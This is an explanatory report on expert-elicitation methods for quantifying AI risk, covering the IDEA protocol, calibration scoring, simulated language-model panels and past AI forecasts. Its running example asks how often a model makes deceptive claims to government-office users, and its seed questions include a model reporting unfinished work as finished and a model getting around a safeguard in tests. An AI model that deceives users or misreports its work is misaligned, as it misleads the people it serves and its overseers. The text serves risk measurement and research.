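It is better to ask experts "In how many of the next 10,000 conversations with government offices will this model make a claim that its own logs contradict?" than "How deceptive is this model?", which has no numerical answer. Someone with the logs could count the cases, so experts who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same thing. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends asking for counts where possible, because they are less ambiguous, and having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the wording.

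If a quantity is too hard to estimate directly, the agency can split it into parts. For example, the yearly loss from deception is the number of conversations that year, times the share with a deceptive answer, times the share of those in which the user acts on it, times the average loss when that happens. The agency can count the conversations itself and ask the experts only about the parts it can't measure.

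SaferAI uses this approach to estimate the harm from criminals who use AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They break the chance of success down by the steps of an attack. One advantage is that the result can be compared with a numerical threshold, such as the American rule that failures preventing an aircraft's safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Another is that a prediction of ten times the damage is much easier to prove wrong than one of "significantly" more.

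When a panel splits a quantity into parts, errors in the parts multiply. If an attack needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack has a 26% chance of success. At 90% per step, the chance is 53%. Estimates that are ten points too high on every step therefore double the final answer, so splitting a quantity is worthwhile only when experts know more about the parts than about the whole.

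### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers in Australia developed it for biosecurity decisions and later tested the full procedure in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Hemming and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and answering up to 30 questions then takes two to six weeks.

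In the first round, each expert investigates the question alone and answers four questions in private:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order of the questions matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they add a range, while people who start with the extremes have to think about what could produce them. For the probability of a single event, organisers leave out the fourth question, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability. They also hold back background figures until after the first round, because experts may anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one.

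Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organisers have to put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. With B for the best guess, L and U for the lowest and highest values, C for the expert's confidence and S for the common level:

standardised lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

standardised upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a tester expects 5 deceptive conversations in 10,000 and is 60% sure the number is between 2 and 12. At a common level of 80%, the lower bound becomes 5 − 3 × 80/60 = 1 and the upper bound 5 + 7 × 80/60 = 14.3. This scaling is crude, but its main purpose is to let members compare answers, and anyone who dislikes the result can change it in the second round. Members choose their own level, rather than all giving an 80% range, because an earlier experiment found that people were less overconfident when they did so.

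Members then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value much higher or lower. They aim to share evidence and find misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree. Afterwards, each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

In one of the guide's examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average in the first round was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had answered 0.50 or less. After a discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. Taking the median in the first round would also have avoided most of the error, but it wouldn't have shown why one expert was so far from the rest.

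Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on questions about natural resources. Pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion round improved them further. This is good evidence for the procedure, though marine scientists can check their estimates by counting starfish and learn from their mistakes. Few people have counted deceptive conversations in government offices, so experts have had less chance to learn how to estimate them.

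### One agreed distribution or several separate ones

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private judgements and a discussion. The group then has to agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so members can agree without giving up their own views.

In SHELF, the group can notice that three members rely on the same company report and count it once, which averaging their estimates cannot do. But a persuasive or senior member may have too much influence over the agreed curve, and the curve can hide disagreement. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot ended 34 points apart on the hardest puzzle, and a reader who saw only one curve for all of them might not have known. For a contested subject like AI risk, IDEA seems the safer choice because it leaves a record of who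 disagreed and by how much.

The way IDEA usually combines answers has a weakness. Most organisers separately average the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Organisers can instead average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. This keeps some probability near 0 to 1 and some near 10 to 11, so the experts' disagreement makes the combined answer uncertain.

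*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared these methods on 33 professional studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 studies, while averaging the probabilities with equal weights failed in one. Hemming and colleagues know about this result and call for more research, but they still recommend averaging the ends because it is quick and easy to explain.

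The choice affects the central estimate as well. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study for the American public health agency CDC in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533. When the organisers instead averaged the whole distributions and then took the middle value, the result was close to 200.

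To average probabilities, the agency has to fit a distribution to each expert's answers, so it must also decide what "best guess" means, which IDEA does not specify. Some experts will give the most likely value, and others will give the median, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low. These can be far apart when the distribution is skewed, so the agency should tell experts which one it wants.

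### Scoring experts with seed questions

Equal weighting gives an expert whose ranges rarely contain the true value as much influence as one whose ranges usually do. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts based on their answers to seed questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they respond.

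For each seed question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones. With N seed questions, actual shares s and expected shares p:

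D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

calibration score = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least D

The chi-squared distribution approximates how far counts in four bins stray from their expected values by chance. The score is therefore a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It is not the probability that the expert is calibrated.

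Suppose that, over ten seed questions, the true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times in an expert's four bins. The two outer bins each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 to the sum, and the two inner bins each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The sum is 0.311, D is 20 times that, or 6.2, and the score is about 0.10. If the true answers instead fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, D is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. The score is also low for experts who are consistently off in one direction. If all ten true answers lie between an expert's 5% and 50% values, they are all within the expert's 5% to 95% ranges, but the score is only about 0.001 because the expert's middle values are always too high.

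A test with only ten questions is lenient. The first expert's 90% ranges missed the true value on four of the ten questions, yet the expert still passed at the usual 5% level. This is partly because the chi-squared curve is only an approximation with so few questions, and an exact count of the possible outcomes gives a score of about 0.06 instead of 0.10. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the score would drop to about 0.006.

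Calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The analyst takes the interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, adds 10% at each end, and finds the share r of that interval that lies in each of the expert's bins:

information score = Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the seed questions

On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56. One who answers 30, 40 and 50 scores 1.15, so halving the 90% range roughly doubles the score.

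An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. Here is how it would work for three invented experts, with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
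| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Bolder | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Boldest | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

Experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges, because information scores usually differ by a factor of a few, while calibration scores can differ by far more. Across Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

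### How many experts pass, and whether weighting helps

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and about three-quarters of the experts would fail this test at the 5% level. If the agency's twelve experts were like them, about three would pass. The agency probably couldn't tell which three from their CVs, since Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, report that years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings don't predict performance on questions like these.

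The equal-weight average nearly always passes the calibration test, even though most of the experts in it fail. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, but in different places. Averaging their probabilities produces a range that covers most of those places and is about as wide as it should be. The combined range can also be too wide to be useful, a problem that performance weights are supposed to reduce.

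Organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so Colson and Cooke tested the weights on seed questions. They used 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the other 20% to score the result, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set, which includes those 33.

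Performance weights did better because they produced narrower ranges. Their average calibration was slightly worse than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but the gain in informativeness more than made up for it. The 42 wins are therefore weaker evidence for using performance weights when an organiser worries more about false confidence than vagueness.

For central estimates, most of the benefit comes from averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, rather than averaging only their middle values. Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging middle values was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight combination. They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means that performance weighting cut the error by 39%, compared with 32% for equal weighting. Moving from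 equal weights to performance weights therefore reduces the remaining error by about 12%, which may not justify the work of writing and checking seed questions.

Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the early evidence came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that this test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average of 50% is right. If the tester removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the tester removes a head instead,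 the combination gives that head only 32%, so the test penalises performance weights whichever toss is removed.

Cooke is right about that bias, and the later tests meet Clemen's main demand by scoring the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the later studies, and their main test uses the model's own scoring rule. More comparisons from people with no stake in the method would be useful.

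In 2015 Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Seed questions might reward skill at stating ranges more than knowledge of the subject, or an expert may have had a bad day.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were just luck by randomly redistributing each of the 49 panels' answers among its members 1,000 times. If they were, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its scrambled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which largely rules out luck. Some experts are better than others at answering seed questions. It is harder to show that they are also better at the target question, and Cooke and colleagues accept that the advantage might not carry over if its causes are specific to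 the seed questions.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to hold back three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analysts held back. In at least 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring combination relied on a single expert, which a regulator would find hard to justify after appointing a panel of twelve.

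The agency may do best to use seed questions to check the panel as a whole. If the equal-weight average does well on them, readers have some reason to trust its other ranges. The agency can also calculate the performance-weighted answer and publish both. If the two are far apart, it should find out what the heavily weighted experts know or assume before choosing between them.

### What seed questions about AI risk could look like

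Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of the target question as an experiment that nobody can afford to run, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has already made but not published. For deception, the agency could use questions like these:

| Possible seed question | When the answer is available | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 300 long test conversations will a given model report unfinished work as finished? | After the test | Tests differ from ordinary use |
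| How many of 200 office workers spotted a false claim in a completed but unpublished trial? | Already known to the organisers | Measures people more than models |
| How many complaints about false claims will government offices record next month? | A month later | Depends on who bothers to complain |
| What will the next version of a model score on a public test? | After its release | Rewards following industry news |

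The first is probably closest to what the agency wants to know. The agency could write ten or fifteen variations, with different models, lengths of conversation and tasks. The three company employees may already know the results for their own employers' models, so the questions should be about other companies' models. Preparing the questions takes work, and in the 2018 ice sheet study, agreeing on the seed questions took more time than writing them.

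Seed questions are less helpful for catastrophes. An expert may be well calibrated about test results, which arrive every week, and badly calibrated about an event that has never happened. The ice sheet experts faced a milder version of this problem. They couldn't check their forecasts against the sea level in 2100, but they could check some of their knowledge against measurements of the same ice. The AI systems that might cause a catastrophe may not exist yet. A panel could still ask about intermediate steps, such as how often a model gets around a safeguard in a controlled test. The answers would show which experts understand those steps, but not who is right about the rest.

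### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI followed its pilot with a much more ambitious study in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios of criminals or states using AI in cyberattacks. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates on one scenario, in which criminals demand ransoms from small and medium-sized companies, and nine (21%) agreed.

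Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in all. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, their confidence in that range and their reasons. They then met online, with superforecasters facilitating, and went through the estimates a second time. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months, which helps explain why only one scenario had a human panel.

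The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit, and partly because people know less about systems they haven't seen. A few very high values pulled the average total risk for this scenario above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so anyone who quotes that average should also give the median.

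Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, since an expert who disagrees with eight informed colleagues arguably ought to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rose together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence.

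Murray and colleagues point out that this doesn't test accuracy, because the whole group might be wrong. An outlier with better information would also have good reason to be confident. Still, it is a reason not to take the ranges at face value, and seed questions would have helped readers judge which ranges to trust. The final simulation gave all nine experts equal weight, so an expert whose ranges were far too narrow counted as much as anyone else.

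Fatigue or confusion may have affected some answers. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and estimated that a quantity with AI would be a third of its stated value without AI. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. SaferAI's experts worked remotely and at their own pace, but giving 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, twice, is demanding.

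Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and present the results as a starting point for criticism. That seems right. The study is more useful for locating disagreements, since a reader who rejects the total can identify which quantity they dispute and argue about that. A regulator could already use it to decide which quantities to measure first.

### Language models as simulated panellists

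SaferAI had human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, so it used a language model for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. Comparisons between the nine scenarios therefore depend mostly on simulated experts.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Small gaps again multiply when the estimates are combined, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts and sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would add less risk than a weaker one.

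In two scenarios, the estimated total risk was lower with current AI than without it. The simulated experts' reason was that clumsy tools can slow skilled attackers down, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If the baseline for damage has a long tail of very costly attacks, cutting off that tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent drop in risk may therefore come from the simulated experts' overconfidence.

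Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They first used questions with known answers, asking panels to predict how well AI systems had scored on three cybersecurity tests, given the scores of other systems. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the other systems' average score. Most of the panels' advantage disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems, so it came largely from knowing which ones were strong. That knowledge is real, but it is very different from knowing how criminals will use AI systems.

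The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates. Across models and tests, the true score fell inside the stated range between 39% and 80% of the time. The panels didn't have to attach a probability to their ranges, so this isn't a strict calibration test, but the ranges missed the true score too often to be treated as 90% ranges.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, including both of SaferAI's. On the pilot's five puzzles, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from human group A's by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Nobody knows which group was right, so GPT-5.1's closeness to group A does not show that its estimates were accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates and was 12.8 points from group A.

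In SaferAI's larger study, both simulated panels gave probabilities close to the humans' but different numbers of attackers and attacks. This time Opus tended to give higher estimates than the humans for the more capable AI systems, whereas SaferAI's own simulated experts had given lower ones. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, so an organiser can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. On sea-level rise, both models' central estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

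The most practical result was finding that one question was ambiguous. Experts had to estimate the size of a ransom payment, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims rather than only those who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They knew the human answer when they reworded the question, so the improved match is weak evidence of accuracy. But an agency could test its draft questions on a language model in an afternoon and find this kind of ambiguity before nine experts spend weeks on them.

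A simulated panel can also show what an estimate depends on. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements published since the original study, GPT-5.1's sea-level estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Few organisers could bring back 22 scientists for the same test. The exercise shows how sensitive the model is to new data, but the human panel might have reacted differently.

Agreement among simulated experts deserves very little weight. In the first round, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel shared its reasons, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore close to one expert answering five times. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread and disagreement between models as signs of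 uncertainty, rather than the final spread within a panel.

Agreement between a simulated panel and a human one isn't independent confirmation either, because the two probably share many errors. The model learned from text that experts wrote, possibly including some of the panel's members, and is given the same briefing. Newer models may estimate better than the ones in these studies, but they will still have learned from the same field. The two research efforts also overlap. Mario Fritz co-wrote SaferAI's study, and *Scalable Delphi* adapted cybersecurity personas from that study.

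If the agency wants a simulated panel, it should run one on several models from different companies after the twelve experts have given their final estimates, so that the output can't influence them. It can then publish each model's answer next to the distribution of the experts' estimates. If a model's answer is far from those estimates, the experts can read the model's reasons and look for evidence they overlooked, but the model's answer shouldn't count toward the average.

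## Comparing expert forecasts about AI with what happened

The agency won't know for months how well its twelve experts estimated the rate of deception, but it can look at how earlier panels did. Since 2022, several groups of experts have made numerical forecasts about AI that researchers could later compare with results. Most groups underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. They also expected some practical effects that turned out smaller than forecast or didn't appear at all.

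### Test scores rose faster than experts expected

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics over four months in 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

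| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 2.3% chance happen occasionally, so the olympiad result alone proves little. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But largely the same improvement in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate surprises.

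An earlier contest supports the same conclusion. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, superforecasters by more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts did worse, but the sentence it quotes from Steinhardt as support is about forecasters in general, so the review's more detailed account seems safer to rely on.

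*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar error. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most thought it would take until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

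The most recent comparisons come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which launched in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists as its experts, alongside 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming tasks, and expected 33% to take until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but the size of the error shows little because, as a reader pointed out under the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

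The panel's spring 2026 forecast for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success also looks low. The panel expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.5 by the end of December. But their figure is for tasks that models complete half the time, and they used a new set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the panel's forecast is too low.

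In 2025 the panel also forecast whether, by 2040, AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, the most optimistic quarter gave it 81% or more, and the most pessimistic quarter gave it 30% or less. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

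An expert who said 60% wasn't wrong, since events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. The surprise is how early this one happened. If the experts had thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and about 7% by November 2026. They probably expected AI to improve over time, and so would have given the first year an even lower chance.

Early results like this one exaggerate how often experts are too cautious. A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can be settled as "yes" as soon as it happens, but as "no" only at the end of 2040. In the first few years, the only such questions settled are those where the breakthrough came early. Forecasts of a value in a fixed year avoid this problem because they can be checked that year whether progress was fast or slow.

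### Some practical effects were smaller than experts expected

Participants were too optimistic on the tournament's fixed-year questions about climate technology. Experts thought machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters thought 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

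A trial by the non-profit Active Site tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

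Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts, which appear here with the rates that the trial's designers had assumed when they chose its size:

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
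|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

With four successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the success rate with language models runs from about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, and so was the superforecasters' 16%. It's much less clear that forecasters overestimated how much AI helps. Their medians imply that language models would make success 2.25 times as likely. The measured ratio was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large harm and the predicted benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

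This also complicates the finding that virologists did worst. They were furthest off on both success rates, but the relative gain implied by their two medians was the smallest, at about a third, compared with a doubling for the superforecasters. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that measure, the virologists were closest. However, the ratio of two medians isn't anyone's forecast, and the groups were small. The difference between the virologists and everyone else was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues call the ranking of the groups robust because it held in more than 75% of resamples, but it could have differed in almost a quarter of them.

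The trial has other limits. Participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though few finished. Nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in reality. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, suggests that such trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because people need time to learn to use a model well and other developers need time to build tools on it.

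METR's own trial of software developers surprised the experts even more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. They also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the study and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

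The two groups came from different fields and their forecasts differed by one percentage point, yet both were almost 60 points from the result. Anyone who had taken their agreement as independent confirmation would have been misled. The developers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. They were reasonable judges of how long each task would take, with predictions that correlated about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

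Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown is specific to its setting. The developers knew their large, old projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began another study in August 2025 with 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more). Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. The 38% saving the experts forecast is at the edge of the interval for returning developers, so their forecast may have been right for a later year.

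Later evidence suggests that the gains are growing, though it doesn't include another clean comparison with unaided work. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that such gains are as large as reported, partly because the developers misjudged their own speed. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with a newer model took 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with an older one reached in eight, but the study had no group without AI.

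METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside, and estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

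### Simple extrapolation as a rival to a panel

An organiser can also forecast without experts, by assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Suppose the last three versions of a model gave deceptive answers in 8%, 6% and 4.5% of the agency's test conversations. A no-change rule predicts 4.5% for the next version. The rate has fallen by a quarter each time, so a trend rule predicts 3.4%. Either takes a minute to work out, and a panel that can't forecast more accurately than these rules adds little.

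In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The participants were still much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked around the third percentile of participants.

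The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A regulator mostly wants to know about the exceptions, which a no-change rule will never predict. Extrapolation also requires past data, so it couldn't have predicted the first trial of novices in a laboratory, and it can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

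Forecasters who extrapolate from past progress still have to choose which part of the record to extend. The panel's median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. In April 2026, the length of the tasks they could complete at that rate was 1.5 hours. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would do so around the end of 2026. Both dates are well before 2030, so the experts must have expected progress to slow down or doubted the benchmark.

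The agency could write down both simple forecasts before its panel meets and show them to members after their first private estimates. Members whose estimates differ from the trend would then explain why. A tester who knows that the next version will work on much longer tasks has a good reason to expect more deception than the trend implies, and that explanation may be more useful to the agency than the estimate itself.

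### Superforecasters and subject experts

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across the tournament, so the overall scores are no reason to prefer either group. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Although the totals are similar, the two groups made different errors. Superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts did, less carbon capture, a smaller fall in the price of hydrogen, and fewer successful novices in the laboratory trial. They were therefore less accurate than the experts when a lot changed, as with AI benchmarks, and more accurate when little did. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether superforecasters judged the laboratory trial better or just tend to predict smaller effects.

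That tendency may be weakening. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the superforecasters' average forecast of AI's effect on society in 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts.

This is a reason for the agency to add superforecasters to its panel rather than replace its experts with them, because the experts are more likely to know that a new kind of model is coming and the superforecasters are more likely to ask how often such news has mattered before. If the agency published each group's median separately, readers could see after a few years whether either group deserves more weight.

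### A share of votes reported as a probability

To score a forecast, people need to know what the forecaster was asked. A Forecasting Research Institute survey described three scenarios for AI progress and asked an expert panel what percentage of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the institute announced that the experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to "slow" progress, but the experts had predicted the panel's choices, not given the probability of each scenario.

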